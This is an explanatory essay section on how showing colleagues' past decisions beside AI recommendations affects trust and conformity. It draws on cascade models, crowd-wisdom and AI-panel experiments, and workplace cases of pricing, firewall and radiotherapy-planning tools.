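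In breast screening, professionals may have to choose between a colleague's judgment and an AI's. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers settle disputed cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested an AI in place of the second reader, using past scans from 50,000 women whose later health was known. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the AI's mistaken calls to bring women back for tests, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer. As with the film reviews, giving people grounds to reject the AI's mistakes also led them to reject some of its correct findings. The whole process was still no worse than using two human readers, within the study's 5% margin.

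Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied something much closer to a social transparency record. They asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of several AI displays summarised how clinicians had treated the 100 most similar patients in a large hospital database. The display didn't name the clinicians or give their reasons, and nothing indicates that they had used an AI.

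Doctors were especially likely to reconsider a plan when they learned that few others had chosen it, which the researchers explicitly observed in four cases. One doctor was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, which remove excess fluid, but noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another approach. Another was reassured that most clinicians had made the same choice. Some dismissed the majority's choice, and one thought that colleagues had acted when they should have waited. When the records showed no consensus, a doctor concluded that there was probably no single right answer. The doctors' reactions were more varied than those of the crowd workers, who generally moved away from the AI's advice. This may be because the doctors knew enough to question what they saw.

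Other displays combined how often clinicians had chosen a treatment with what happened to the patients. This fills another gap in the film-review experiments, but past results can mislead. For two patients, giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure appeared to have the best outcomes, and many of the doctors disagreed. The doctors may well have been right, because clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die even if the treatment helps. Sales records can mislead in the same way. If sellers offer discounts mainly to reluctant clients, discounted offers may fail more often than full-price ones even though each discount improved the chance of a sale.

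Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors' decisions were correct, and only five or six doctors used each display with a given patient. For one woman in her eighties, many doctors were choosing between fluids and drugs to raise her blood pressure. When doctors saw that most clinicians had not used the drugs in similar cases, they all gave her fluids. Her own clinicians had not used the drugs either, but they had given her diuretics, which remove fluid from the body.

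## When colleagues' judgments produce conformity

Many of the people Ehsan et al. interviewed worried that records of colleagues' decisions would bias users, above all through groupthink, in which people go along with the majority instead of judging the case themselves. Some expected users to follow particular people, such as a senior colleague or a friend. One interviewee was reluctant to use the records in hiring at all, because bias, cherry-picking and groupthink would do much more harm there.

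Employers already follow each other in hiring without any such record. They rarely know which other firms have rejected an applicant, but they can guess from a gap in the CV that some have. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on how people learn from each other's choices, cites field experiments in which employers held unemployment against applicants for this reason. If a hiring tool listed colleagues' rejections, recruiters would no longer need to guess, and an applicant whom one recruiter wrongly rejected might not get a fresh look from the next.

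### Two reasons to follow a colleague

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others who may know more, from normative conformity, in which they follow others to be accepted or to avoid the consequences of standing out. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes Solomon Asch's classic demonstration of conformity, in which the people around a participant all gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. Participants went along with them in 37% of trials on average. Because the right answer was obvious, a belief that the others knew better is unlikely to be the only explanation.

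One entry in a social transparency record can prompt both kinds of conformity. A seller who reads that Jess, the director in the pricing scenario, sold below cost may lower the price for either of two reasons. The seller may conclude that clients like this one cannot pay more, or that nobody will complain about a discount and that losing the client at full price would look foolish after a director had given one.

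If the seller learns that this client has plenty of money, the first thought no longer supports a discount, but the second still does, because following the director's example still protects the seller from blame. A company that wants to reduce conformity therefore needs to know which thought is behind it, since better information about clients does little for someone who is afraid of being the only person to charge full price.

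### How an information cascade starts

Even people who have no wish to fit in can all make the same mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explain this with a model in which people decide one after another and see all earlier choices. At some point it becomes sensible to follow those choices and ignore one's own evidence. Each new choice then adds no information, which is called an informational cascade.

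In a version with sellers, a company starts selling to a new type of client, and each seller has to choose between the standard price and a discount. One choice is right for all such clients, and at the start both are equally likely to be right. Each seller phones a contact and gets a hint that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other sellers' hints. Sellers can see earlier choices but not the hints behind them or the results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a seller follows their own hint.

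The first seller has only their own hint and follows it, so the second seller can infer that hint from the choice. If the second seller's hint agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and they follow their own hint. Either way, the second seller's choice reveals their hint too.

Now suppose both sellers gave a discount, and the third seller's hint points to the standard price. That makes two hints against one, so the discount still has a 70% chance of being right, and the third seller should offer it. A third seller whose hint pointed to the discount would do the same. The fourth seller therefore learns nothing from the third seller's choice and is in the same position, as is every later seller. If the first two sellers had made different choices, their hints would have cancelled out, and the third seller would have been in the same position as the first.

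The probability that the first two hints are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the hints differ, the process starts again with the next two sellers. So 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, of cascades are wrong, however many people join. After ten sellers, a cascade has started in about 99% of cases.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong decision |
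|---|---|
| **One seller, using only their own hint** | 30% |
| **A late seller in a cascade** | 15.5% |
| **The majority of 9 sellers who decided independently** | 10% |
| **The majority of 25 sellers who decided independently** | Under 2% |

Sellers who decide later are right to follow the others, since they would be wrong twice as often on their own. But the group loses out, because the hundredth seller knows no more than the third, even though the company's sellers have made a hundred phone calls between them.

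The share of cascades that are wrong depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes the second person's choice less revealing. Under this rule, about 25% of cascades are wrong when hints are 70% accurate. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both rules.

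The model also depends on hiding the hints. If everyone could see them, later sellers could learn from a hint even when the seller who received it had gone against it, and a long enough run of contrary hints would change their behaviour. This is a good argument for including the "why" in a social transparency record. A reader told only that seven of ten colleagues gave a discount is in the position of the third seller, who sees what others decided but not their reasons. The 2021 survey mentions a case of the same problem in which patients refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them, even though an earlier patient may have had a reason that applied to nobody else.

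Comments prevent a cascade only if people write down their own evidence. If the fourth seller writes "everyone is discounting for these clients", the fifth learns nothing new. A comment like "My contact thought the standard price was fine, but I went with the others" would be much more useful, but few people would want to record that in a company database.

### Colleagues who saw the same AI recommendation

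In the seller example, the first two choices are informative because they come from separate phone calls, but colleagues who use an AI system have usually all seen its recommendation before choosing. Suppose an AI recommends the same price to every seller and is right 75% of the time. Its advice is better evidence than any one seller's hint, so the first seller follows it even when the hint disagrees, and so does every later seller. Fifty acceptances are therefore no stronger evidence that the price is right than the recommendation alone.

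The AI is more accurate than any individual seller, yet it helps only the first two sellers and makes the rest less accurate. With it, every seller is wrong 25% of the time. Without it, the first two would be wrong 30% of the time, the third about 22%, and late sellers 15.5%. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that, in general, a public signal slightly better than people's private ones can lower average accuracy, because people stop using what they know. A sufficiently accurate AI avoids this problem. If it were right 90% of the time, every seller would do better by following it.

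A reader who treated colleagues' choices as independent evidence would also become far too confident. If ten sellers with independent hints that were each 70% accurate all chose the same price, the odds that they were right would be more than 4,700 to 1. The odds are only 3 to 1 if all ten followed the AI, because they are then right 75% of the time.

One rejection with a good reason can be stronger evidence than 50 acceptances. In this example, no seller with an ordinary hint would reject the AI's advice, so one who does must have better information, such as a budget limit that the client stated outright. A rejection is much weaker evidence where people reject advice out of habit, as doctors often did with the prescription warnings in Riyadh.

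A respected colleague can have the same effect as the AI. If a director decides first and has slightly better information than everyone else, the second seller should already follow, and the group ends up relying on one person's judgment. The survey calls such people fashion leaders. Its remedy is to have people decide in reverse order of seniority, as judges did in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. Some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

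### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model by drawing balls from one of two urns. In each round, six participants took turns guessing which urn was in use, and earned money if they were right. Each participant heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one draw, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

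However, people followed others less reliably than the model predicts. According to Goeree and colleagues, participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Goeree and colleagues then ran longer sequences of 20 or 40 people. Cascades started in all 322, but someone broke the pattern in 297. In 84% of the breaks, the person's own draw had contradicted the cascade, so breaking it gave later people useful information. Cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

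This is encouraging for large companies with many similar decisions, since a wrong pattern is unlikely to last forever, but less so for a security team that handles a certain kind of threat five times a year. The urn experiments also had no penalty for disagreeing. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) included a version in which people had an incentive to match others' reports, as employees often do, and found substantial cascades.

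The 2021 survey describes field experiments in which professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. Neither the traders nor the students could read anything like a colleague's written reasons, so these experiments apply best to displays that show only what people chose.

### Less diversity, more confidence

Many decisions, such as setting a price, require a number instead of a choice between two options. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 people estimate the answers to factual questions and then revise their estimates. Some saw other people's estimates, either averaged or listed individually. Their estimates became less diverse, but the group's collective error did not fall. People also became more confident as their answers converged,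 but no more accurate.

The researchers describe another effect, which they call range reduction. Say four sellers think a client can pay $70, $85, $95 and $130. After seeing each other's figures, they revise them to $90, $94, $96 and $100. The average is $95 both times. If the client can really pay $120, a manager could see from the first estimates that the figure might be that high. From the revised estimates, the manager would think the sellers agree on something between $90 and $100, a range that excludes the true figure.

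Each seller might still have gained. In this example, the average distance from $120 falls from $30 to $25, because the lowest estimates moved up by more than the highest one moved away. Whether convergence is harmful depends partly on who uses the estimates. A seller who needs one good price may benefit, while a manager who wants to know how uncertain the price is loses evidence of that uncertainty. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model of such experiments to argue that whether social influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group was at the start.

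Lorenz and colleagues' results resemble those of the pricing interviews, where prices also converged and confidence rose. But participants in the Lorenz study saw only numbers, whereas a comment about a client's budget could improve a group's average as well as narrow its range.

A single early opinion can also influence many later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a social news website a fake first vote. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

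Since the researchers assigned the votes at random, the comments that received them were no better than the others. Praise in a company's first few entries about a new AI tool could similarly attract more praise. The size of the effect would probably differ, because voting for a stranger's comment takes a second and has no consequences for the voter. A seller who follows a bad example, however, may lose a client, and the lost sale will appear in the record.

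### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba studied conformity to several AI advisers rather than colleagues. They recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing website and gave each of them 50 cases from one of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each case, participants first recorded their own answer, which was right 64% of the time on average. They then saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and gave a final answer.

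Panels of three improved accuracy over a single AI in two of the three tasks, from about 71% to 74% for incomes, for example. Panels of five were not significantly better than one AI in any task. How far people followed a panel depended heavily on whether its members agreed. These are the results for panels of three:

| | Incomes | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the answer of a unanimous panel** | 84% | 56% | 63% |
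| **Switched to the answer of a 2–1 majority** | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| **Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong** | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| **Kept a right answer when a 2–1 majority was wrong** | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Much of this switching was reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but a 2–1 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one AI. People were therefore right to treat unanimity as much stronger evidence than a 2–1 majority. But these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were likely to share some mistakes, which made their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. Agreement among colleagues who have all read the same AI recommendation is weaker evidence for the same reason.

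Participants reported little social pressure from the AIs, rating it between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on them. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with a majority, and in some groups those who felt more pressure also switched more often, but most of the effect seems to have been informational.

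With real colleagues, people would probably also conform to gain approval or avoid disapproval, which is called normative conformity. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 75 people estimated lengths on a screen, saw a partner's estimate and adjusted their own. One algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, but participants believed that they came from a person, a humanoid robot or a computer. Participants adjusted their estimates most towards the robot's. The researchers concluded that the robot and computer influenced people because of how competent they seemed, while social norms also affected how people responded to another person. An AI panel can therefore show how people react when many advisers agree, but not how they react when one adviser decides on their promotion.

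### When everyone copies and nobody checks

Conformity can also leave people with less to learn from. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour occasionally changes. Each person can try to find the best behaviour themselves, which carries a penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time, or can copy, without penalty, an AI that has learned from the whole population.

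Copying works well while many people are still finding things out for themselves. As more people copy, fewer notice that the world has changed, and the AI passes on outdated behaviour. Eventually copying works no better than finding out for oneself, and the population knows the right behaviour no more often than it would without the AI. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found the same result in 1988 for people who copy each other. Collins and colleagues also tried making the AI unavailable whenever finding out for oneself was more likely to succeed, but this did not help the population.

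Critical copying did help. People using this strategy look at the AI's answer and, if it is wrong, work out the right one themselves. However, the simulation assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, which users of a real AI often can't do. In another version, each use of the AI made a person worse at finding things out, which lowered the population's knowledge. That knowledge recovered when people could also learn from each other, which took more effort than using the AI but didn't weaken their ability to find things out.

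These results come from simulated people who follow simple rules, so they are not evidence of what a sales team would do. But they describe a risk for a pricing tool that the company retrains on its sellers' decisions. If the sellers copy the tool and the tool learns from the sellers, nobody may phone a client to ask whether the budget freeze has ended. Dates and reasons in the record make this less likely, because a reader can see, for example, that nobody has asked since March.

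### Ways to reduce conformity

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all recorded their own judgment first, and most still switched when a unanimous panel disagreed with them. Most of the pricing interviewees also lowered a price they had already named. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so recording a judgment first may still have reduced conformity. It more clearly helps later users. If the tool stores each seller's first judgment as well as the final price, the tenth seller can see nine separate judgments, even if all nine sellers offered the same discount. This works only if sellers record their first judgments before seeing the AI's price or their colleagues' choices.

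The cascade model supports showing reasons before counts, since reasons can reveal the evidence that choices conceal, but none of these experiments compared the two orders. Reasons can also increase conformity. In the experiment on moral choices described earlier, AI recommendations swayed people much more when they came with a justification. If one seller writes that hospital budgets are frozen and four others repeat it, the reader also seems to have five sources instead of one. A form could include the question "How do you know?" so that the tool can distinguish between what a seller heard from a client and what the seller read in a colleague's comment.

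**Showing dissent.** In panels of five, one dissenting AI reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. The drop for incomes, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. Dissent also made participants less likely to accept correct advice. In the reoffending task, participants who were wrong switched to a correct majority answer 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but 35% of the time when one AI dissented. When the panel split 3–2, advice did not improve accuracy in any task, and some participants found the disagreement confusing. A tool should therefore show real dissent in proportion to how common it is. If two of 200 sellers rejected the AI's price, showing one acceptance beside one rejection would suggest an even split.

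Showing outcomes is in theory a strong remedy for a cascade, because people in one are acting on very little evidence and a few clear results can change their minds. In pricing, though, a mistaken cascade of discounts can look correct, because a successful discount doesn't show whether the client would have paid more. To find out, the company would need some sellers to offer the standard price.

**Delaying the display.** In the seller example, the company could hide everyone's choices until nine sellers have decided. Those nine would make 2.7 mistakes between them on average, compared with 1.9 if they could see each other's choices from the start. Every later seller would then be wrong at most 10% of the time instead of about 15.5%, which would make up for the extra early mistakes within about 15 more sellers. Delaying the display makes sense for a common type of decision that will stay the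 same for a while. For a rare one, the ninth case might come years after the first. The delay would also achieve little if all nine sellers had simply accepted the AI's recommendation.

These remedies mainly address informational conformity. Hiding names, which several interviewees suggested for other reasons, would make it harder to defer to a director or a friend. But someone who fears blame can still protect themselves by following an anonymous majority. That fear depends on how managers treat a seller who departs from the usual practice for a good reason and loses the sale.

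### When following precedent is useful

Companies sometimes want conformity. New employees can learn from past cases what the company finds acceptable, which one interviewee said is often not in any rule book. Others mentioned audits and the standardisation of medical treatment, where unexplained differences between colleagues are a problem in themselves. If two similar clients compare prices and one has paid 30% more, the company may lose both, even if each seller had a defensible reason.

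Bikhchandani and colleagues list the benefit of doing what others do among the ordinary causes of uniform behaviour. Drivers keep to the same side of the road because each is safer doing what the others do, and it matters little which side they use. Company decisions usually involve both conventions and questions of fact. A standard discount for charities is largely a convention, and sellers should follow it even if they would have chosen another figure. But whether a particular charity is about to go bankrupt is a question of fact, and a colleague's guess shouldn't settle it.

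In hiring, treating applicants consistently is part of treating them fairly, and precedent can stop one recruiter from demanding a degree that nobody else requires. But if the first few recruiters wrongly marked down people who had taken time off to care for a relative, recruiters who followed their example would repeat the mistake with every such applicant. Recruiters judging independently would make different mistakes, which is also unfair but leaves each applicant some chance.

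Seeing colleagues' past decisions can also make people less likely to defer to the AI, because a colleague's earlier rejection gives them some protection if they disagree with the AI too. An interviewee in cybersecurity said that newcomers escalate every alert because they are afraid, even though many are false alarms. Seeing why experienced analysts dismissed similar alerts could give newcomers the confidence to do the same. But if they learn only that senior analysts usually dismiss such alerts, and not why, they may dismiss a real one too.

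## Use in a company's pricing tool

Some companies have added colleagues' records to AI tools their staff use in daily work. The most detailed account, *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023), describes a pricing tool much like the one in the Scout Inc. scenario. It calls the tool Kuro and its owner SalesCorp, both pseudonyms. SalesCorp, a Fortune 100 technology company, spent $5 million on Kuro to help its sellers price hardware, software and cloud services for other businesses. A typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million, and a client lost over price might take years of later business elsewhere.

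The pricing tool, Kuro, had a reported accuracy of 90%. Each recommendation came with the three features that most influenced it and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. SalesCorp introduced Kuro to sellers as a "virtual experienced peer who is always there", but only 10% of sellers used it, and only 2% of those users found it useful.

### Why sellers ignored Kuro

SalesCorp recruited one of the paper's authors, who worked on the problem for a year. Junior and senior sellers had nearly opposite reasons for ignoring the pricing tool, Kuro. Junior sellers tended to see it as "godlike" and felt they had no standing to disagree with it, so they didn't consult it at all. Senior sellers thought they knew better than the tool. More proof of Kuro's accuracy might have won over some senior sellers, but it would have made the tool even harder for junior sellers to contradict.

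Rejecting a recommendation also took a lot of work, because sellers who overrode Kuro's price faced audits and escalations. They could avoid both by ignoring the tool. Entry-level sellers didn't know how far from Kuro's price they were allowed to go. A record of coworkers' decisions could help with that, but it could not shorten an audit, and Ehsan and colleagues do not report any change to the audit rules.

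The technical explanations gave sellers little to act on. One seller asked of Kuro's score, "Confidence with respect to what?" The designers had also assumed that one seller would work with one AI, but a team of about five people of different ranks typically served each client. Many sellers got around this by walking over to a colleague and asking about their experience, even before researchers offered to share it with them.

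### From a spreadsheet to the 4W

The first version required no changes to Kuro. The researchers asked sellers to pin a shared Google spreadsheet in their channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Whenever Kuro gave a borderline recommendation, sellers were to enter the case number, whether they had accepted the price, and a tweet-length reason. Within a week, the spreadsheet had over 400 entries. Sellers also started adding "+1" to comments they found useful. Engagement with Kuro rose from 10% to 42%, even though sellers had to leave their usual software to read or write an entry.

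The spreadsheet did not record whether the client had bought, which is what the people interviewed in 2021 most wanted to see in a record. Few sales of this size could have closed within a week anyway. Early readers therefore saw what colleagues had decided and why, but had little evidence of whether those decisions were right. This was apparently enough to bring many of them back to the tool. The exercise itself may also have produced part of the increase, because sellers have to consult Kuro before logging its recommendation.

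The trial gave the researchers grounds to propose changes to the software. They used participatory design, in which the people affected help shape a product, to develop a display that put the 4W next to Kuro's price and technical explanation. Engagement then reached 87%. Sellers said they understood Kuro better now that they could see its recommendations alongside what people had done with them.

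### What the engagement figures leave out

A rise from 10% to 87% is too large to be chance, and the jump after the spreadsheet suggests that colleagues' records contributed to it. But there was no comparison group, and other things had also changed at SalesCorp. Sellers had regarded the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate them out of their jobs, and a year of interviews about what sellers needed may have softened that view. Ehsan and colleagues also mention educational initiatives in the Kuro case but don't describe them.

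SalesCorp could have given the new display to randomly chosen client teams and left the others with the old version of Kuro. If engagement in the other teams had risen to 60% over the same period, the records would account for only 27 of the 77 percentage points.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied a tool that recommends clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara. It compared managers in countries where franchisees run the shops with managers in countries where Zara owns them. Franchise managers initially followed 46.4% of the tool's recommendations. Zara first added a measure of how much revenue the manager's sale was bringing in, which had no significant effect. A year later, it added the manager's own figure from the previous year as a benchmark. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points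 relative to managers in the Zara-owned shops. The groups were not assigned at random, and managers in the Zara-owned shops had helped to improve the tool, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a general trend is unlikely to explain the increase, and the result shows that a company can increase the use of a pricing tool without showing anyone a colleague's decision.

Two of the Kuro researchers, Ehsan and Riedl, had co-written the original proposal for social transparency, so they were evaluating an idea they had helped develop. The team also used that proposal as an example when introducing workshop participants to the problem. Sellers' wishes shaped the display, which probably improved it but may also have made them keener to use and praise it. Sellers who receive a finished product from head office might respond less warmly. Because SalesCorp is a pseudonym, outsiders cannot check the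 figures.

Even a perfectly measured rise in engagement would not show that sellers set better prices. Ehsan and colleagues don't report three other measures that would help show whether sellers did.

The 90% accuracy figure describes Kuro alone, and Ehsan and colleagues do not explain what counts as an accurate price. Measuring the accuracy of the prices sellers offered before and after the change would have shown whether the records improved their judgment, and whether sellers with Kuro did better than Kuro alone. If they did worse, the company would have a reason to question the overrides that the records encouraged.

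Revenue would have shown whether greater use of Kuro brought in more money, but it can rise while profit falls. If sellers make 100 offers of $1 million for a product that costs $700,000 to supply, and 40 clients accept, revenue is $40 million and profit is $12 million. If colleagues' examples then persuade all the sellers to give a 10% discount and 50 clients accept, revenue rises to $45 million but profit falls to $10 million, even if engagement is 87% in both cases.

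Zara had better grounds for wanting its managers to follow the tool, because a pilot had already found that it raised revenue by almost 6%. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* reports a field experiment at an aluminium retailer in which profit was 11% higher on quotes where salespeople saw their own model's price than in a control condition. But the researchers estimated that salespeople did better than the model on unusual or complex quotes. Some of the senior sellers at SalesCorp who thought they knew better than Kuro may therefore have been right about some of their deals.

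Appropriate rejection is the share of wrong recommendations that sellers turn down, and it has to be read together with the share of right ones they accept. If Kuro makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, sellers who consult it 10% of the time will see about 10 wrong prices, and sellers who consult it 87% of the time will see about 87. Sellers who accept everything will offer all 87, while sellers who use their colleagues' reasons well may reject most of them, but the engagement figure will be the same for both groups.

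Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the value of rejections at the online fashion retailer Zalando by blocking some of its managers' overrides. In the first experiment, on 32,000 products, they used a formula to predict which overrides would do badly and blocked only those, which raised profits. In the second, on 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. A similar test at SalesCorp would have shown whether its sellers' rejections made or lost money.

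### A firewall tool with the same problem

The 2023 paper also gives figures for what appears to be the firewall tool that Ehsan described in The Gradient. SecureCorp, a pseudonym for a Fortune 500 security company that mainly served banks, had spent $10 million on the tool, Atlas. It had a reported accuracy of 92%, but only 2% of the workforce engaged with it.

Ehsan and colleagues shadowed ten analysts for two weeks and then interviewed them. The analysts all knew the story of Julie, a colleague who had lost her job after following Atlas's mistaken recommendation to close some ports. One of them asked why he should trust something that had "no skin in the game". The analysts knew little about how Atlas worked, and SecureCorp's developers couldn't inspect the model because a vendor had supplied it.

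The company responded with several changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| **Analysts took the blame for the AI's mistakes** | Managers renegotiated liability with the vendor, and training explained the new terms |
| **Analysts did not know the limits of the data and the model** | The researchers explained them, and the screen showed when the data had last been updated |
| **Analysts made risky decisions alone** | The screen showed how colleagues had handled similar recommendations, and why |

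The solution included colleagues' records, in a form that the analysts had largely chosen. They voted against showing names and asked for years of experience instead. They also wanted to see whether each decision had removed the threat. They agreed on a standard template for explaining each decision, whereas the sellers at SalesCorp had liked writing tweet-length explanations.

Engagement was 93% within a month and averaged 94% over the next four months, which makes novelty a less likely explanation. But Atlas provides weaker evidence than Kuro for the value of colleagues' records in particular. The new liability terms directly addressed what analysts feared after Julie's dismissal, and Ehsan and colleagues say these terms brought psychological relief. They also say learning what the data and model could and could not do was enough to change how much analysts trusted Atlas. If SecureCorp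 had introduced the liability terms first and the records a few months later, it could have seen how much each contributed.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the records "appropriately calibrated" the analysts' trust, but they report no comparison between what analysts accepted and what was correct. In Julie's case, the mistake got through because the analyst had engaged with the AI.

Another case in the paper is a prototype that used patients' Facebook posts to help mental-health clinicians. It had no record of colleagues' decisions, but the clinicians who tried it wanted one. A therapist who saw signs of worsening symptoms, for example, would want to know why the patient's psychiatrist had not acted on them.

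### A hospital where staff relied on the AI too much

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) write that social transparency has a "proven record of successful real-world adoption". Of the five works they cite for this, only the 2023 paper describes companies using it. The others are the 2021 interviews, the proposal for a fifth W, a literature review, and another 2023 paper, *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems*, by Soroko, Savino and colleagues. Soroko and colleagues showed 12 system administrators a mock-up of an AI firewall and concluded that colleagues' records could help, but only if the records included relevant context and met the administrators' standards of quality.

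The 2026 paper adds a study of a real deployment in a hospital system with five sites. The AI, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The researchers followed its first year of routine use through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans.

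Unlike Kuro and Atlas, RadPlan was popular from the start, and planning became 15% faster. But after a few months, some staff felt they were approving its plans too easily. One dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers then added a 4W record to RadPlan, hoping that colleagues' reasons for changing a plan would make people stop and think. For instance, an entry could explain that visa restrictions, which RadPlan's data might not include, limited the treatment choices for a patient from abroad.

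Participants said that seeing colleagues override the AI stopped them from accepting its output without question. One doctor reported that in a single month the team caught 23 violations of dose limits that RadPlan had missed. This is closer to a measure of appropriate rejection than anything reported for Kuro or Atlas, but it is one participant's count. Without a figure for the months before the record was introduced, nobody can tell how many of the 23 the staff would have caught anyway. The count also excludes good plans that they changed for the worse. The team had also used the record to argue successfully against a staff cut, which gave them a reason to look hard for the AI's failures.

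The study had no comparison group either, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the record did not solve the whole problem. Staff had been using it for several weeks by about the fifth month. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. One of the people who credited the record with sharpening their manual skills, a physicist, also said of planning without the AI, "It's like I've unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart."

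## What the record exposes about colleagues, and why they would contribute

The hospital team argued against a staff cut with its own record of corrections to RadPlan. Managers could have used the same record against individuals by counting how often each person approved the AI's plans without changing them. A 4W record contains information about both an AI system and the people who use it, and the people Ehsan and colleagues interviewed expected this to have good and bad effects.

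### What colleagues would learn about their company

Some interviewees inferred the company's unwritten norms from the pricing scenario. One concluded from Jess's discount that the company valued its relationships with customers. Another said the comments showed what the company expected and "what I can also get away with". New employees otherwise learn such things by asking around or by making mistakes. But three entries are a small sample, and a director may get away with a discount that a new seller would not.

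Other interviewees wanted to know whom to ask. A transactive memory system is a group's way of storing and retrieving knowledge spread among its members, who rely on knowing who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) credits the idea to Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel in 1985. Wegner compares such groups to networked computers and says they have to keep track of who knows what, decide who should remember new information, and plan how to find it again.

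Ruth's entry about the hospital group, from the earlier pricing example, helps with all three. Owen can see that Ruth knows how hospitals budget. If colleagues keep finding hospital cases under her name, they may start sending her news about hospitals. When they need that news later, they know to call her. Her comment can be short because she remembers far more than she typed, but if she leaves the company, her colleagues will have only the comment.

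A security architect said this kind of "institutional memory" is essential but almost never written down, which makes it hard to train newcomers to react properly to alerts. Some teams already keep partial versions by hand. One posts its incident reports to a Slack channel with tagged comments, another keeps a timeline of false alarms, and a third has a shared collection of tips about particular clients. People will evidently do some of this work without a special tool, at least for close colleagues.

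Interviewees also expected the record to help in audits of banks and sales teams, and in reviews after a cyberattack, because it would show who had followed the AI and why. The analyst most enthusiastic about this also saw "a dark side". Reviews at the analyst's own company focused on the problem and not the person, but employees of a company that likes to watch its staff would be "out of luck".

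### One entry and three readers

In an invented example, Nadia, a junior security analyst, receives an AI alert at 2:40 a.m. that a payroll server is sending out an unusual amount of data. The AI recommends disconnecting the server. Nadia rejects the recommendation and writes: "Looks like the nightly backup. Marcus dismissed the same pattern in April." Three days later, the company discovers that an intruder was copying payroll files, and the tool adds this outcome to her entry.

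Tomas, a peer who works the next night shift, learns from Nadia's entry that a theft can look like a backup and that he should check where the data is going. He can also ask her what else she saw. The entry is useful to him because it includes her reason. A bare "rejected; threat was real" would only make him more nervous about every alert.

Nadia's manager sees from one entry in the record that Nadia, a junior analyst, ignored a correct warning. To judge her fairly, the manager needs to see her other decisions too. Suppose each analyst receives 200 alerts a month, of which 4 are real. Nadia escalates 20, including 3 of the real ones, and dismisses the rest. A colleague escalates all 200. The colleague misses nothing but gives senior analysts 196 false alarms to investigate, compared with Nadia's 17. One missed theft may still be worse than the time wasted on false alarms, but the manager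 can't weigh the two from a single entry.

An auditor wants to know whether the rules allowed a junior analyst to reject such an alert alone, and whether the screen showed where the data was going. Marcus's entry also matters, because if the company trained newcomers to follow precedents in the record, it shares responsibility for what happened when Nadia followed one. The auditor needs Nadia's original words and the time she wrote them, while Tomas needs a correction. The tool can serve both by locking the original entry and attaching the correction as a dated note.

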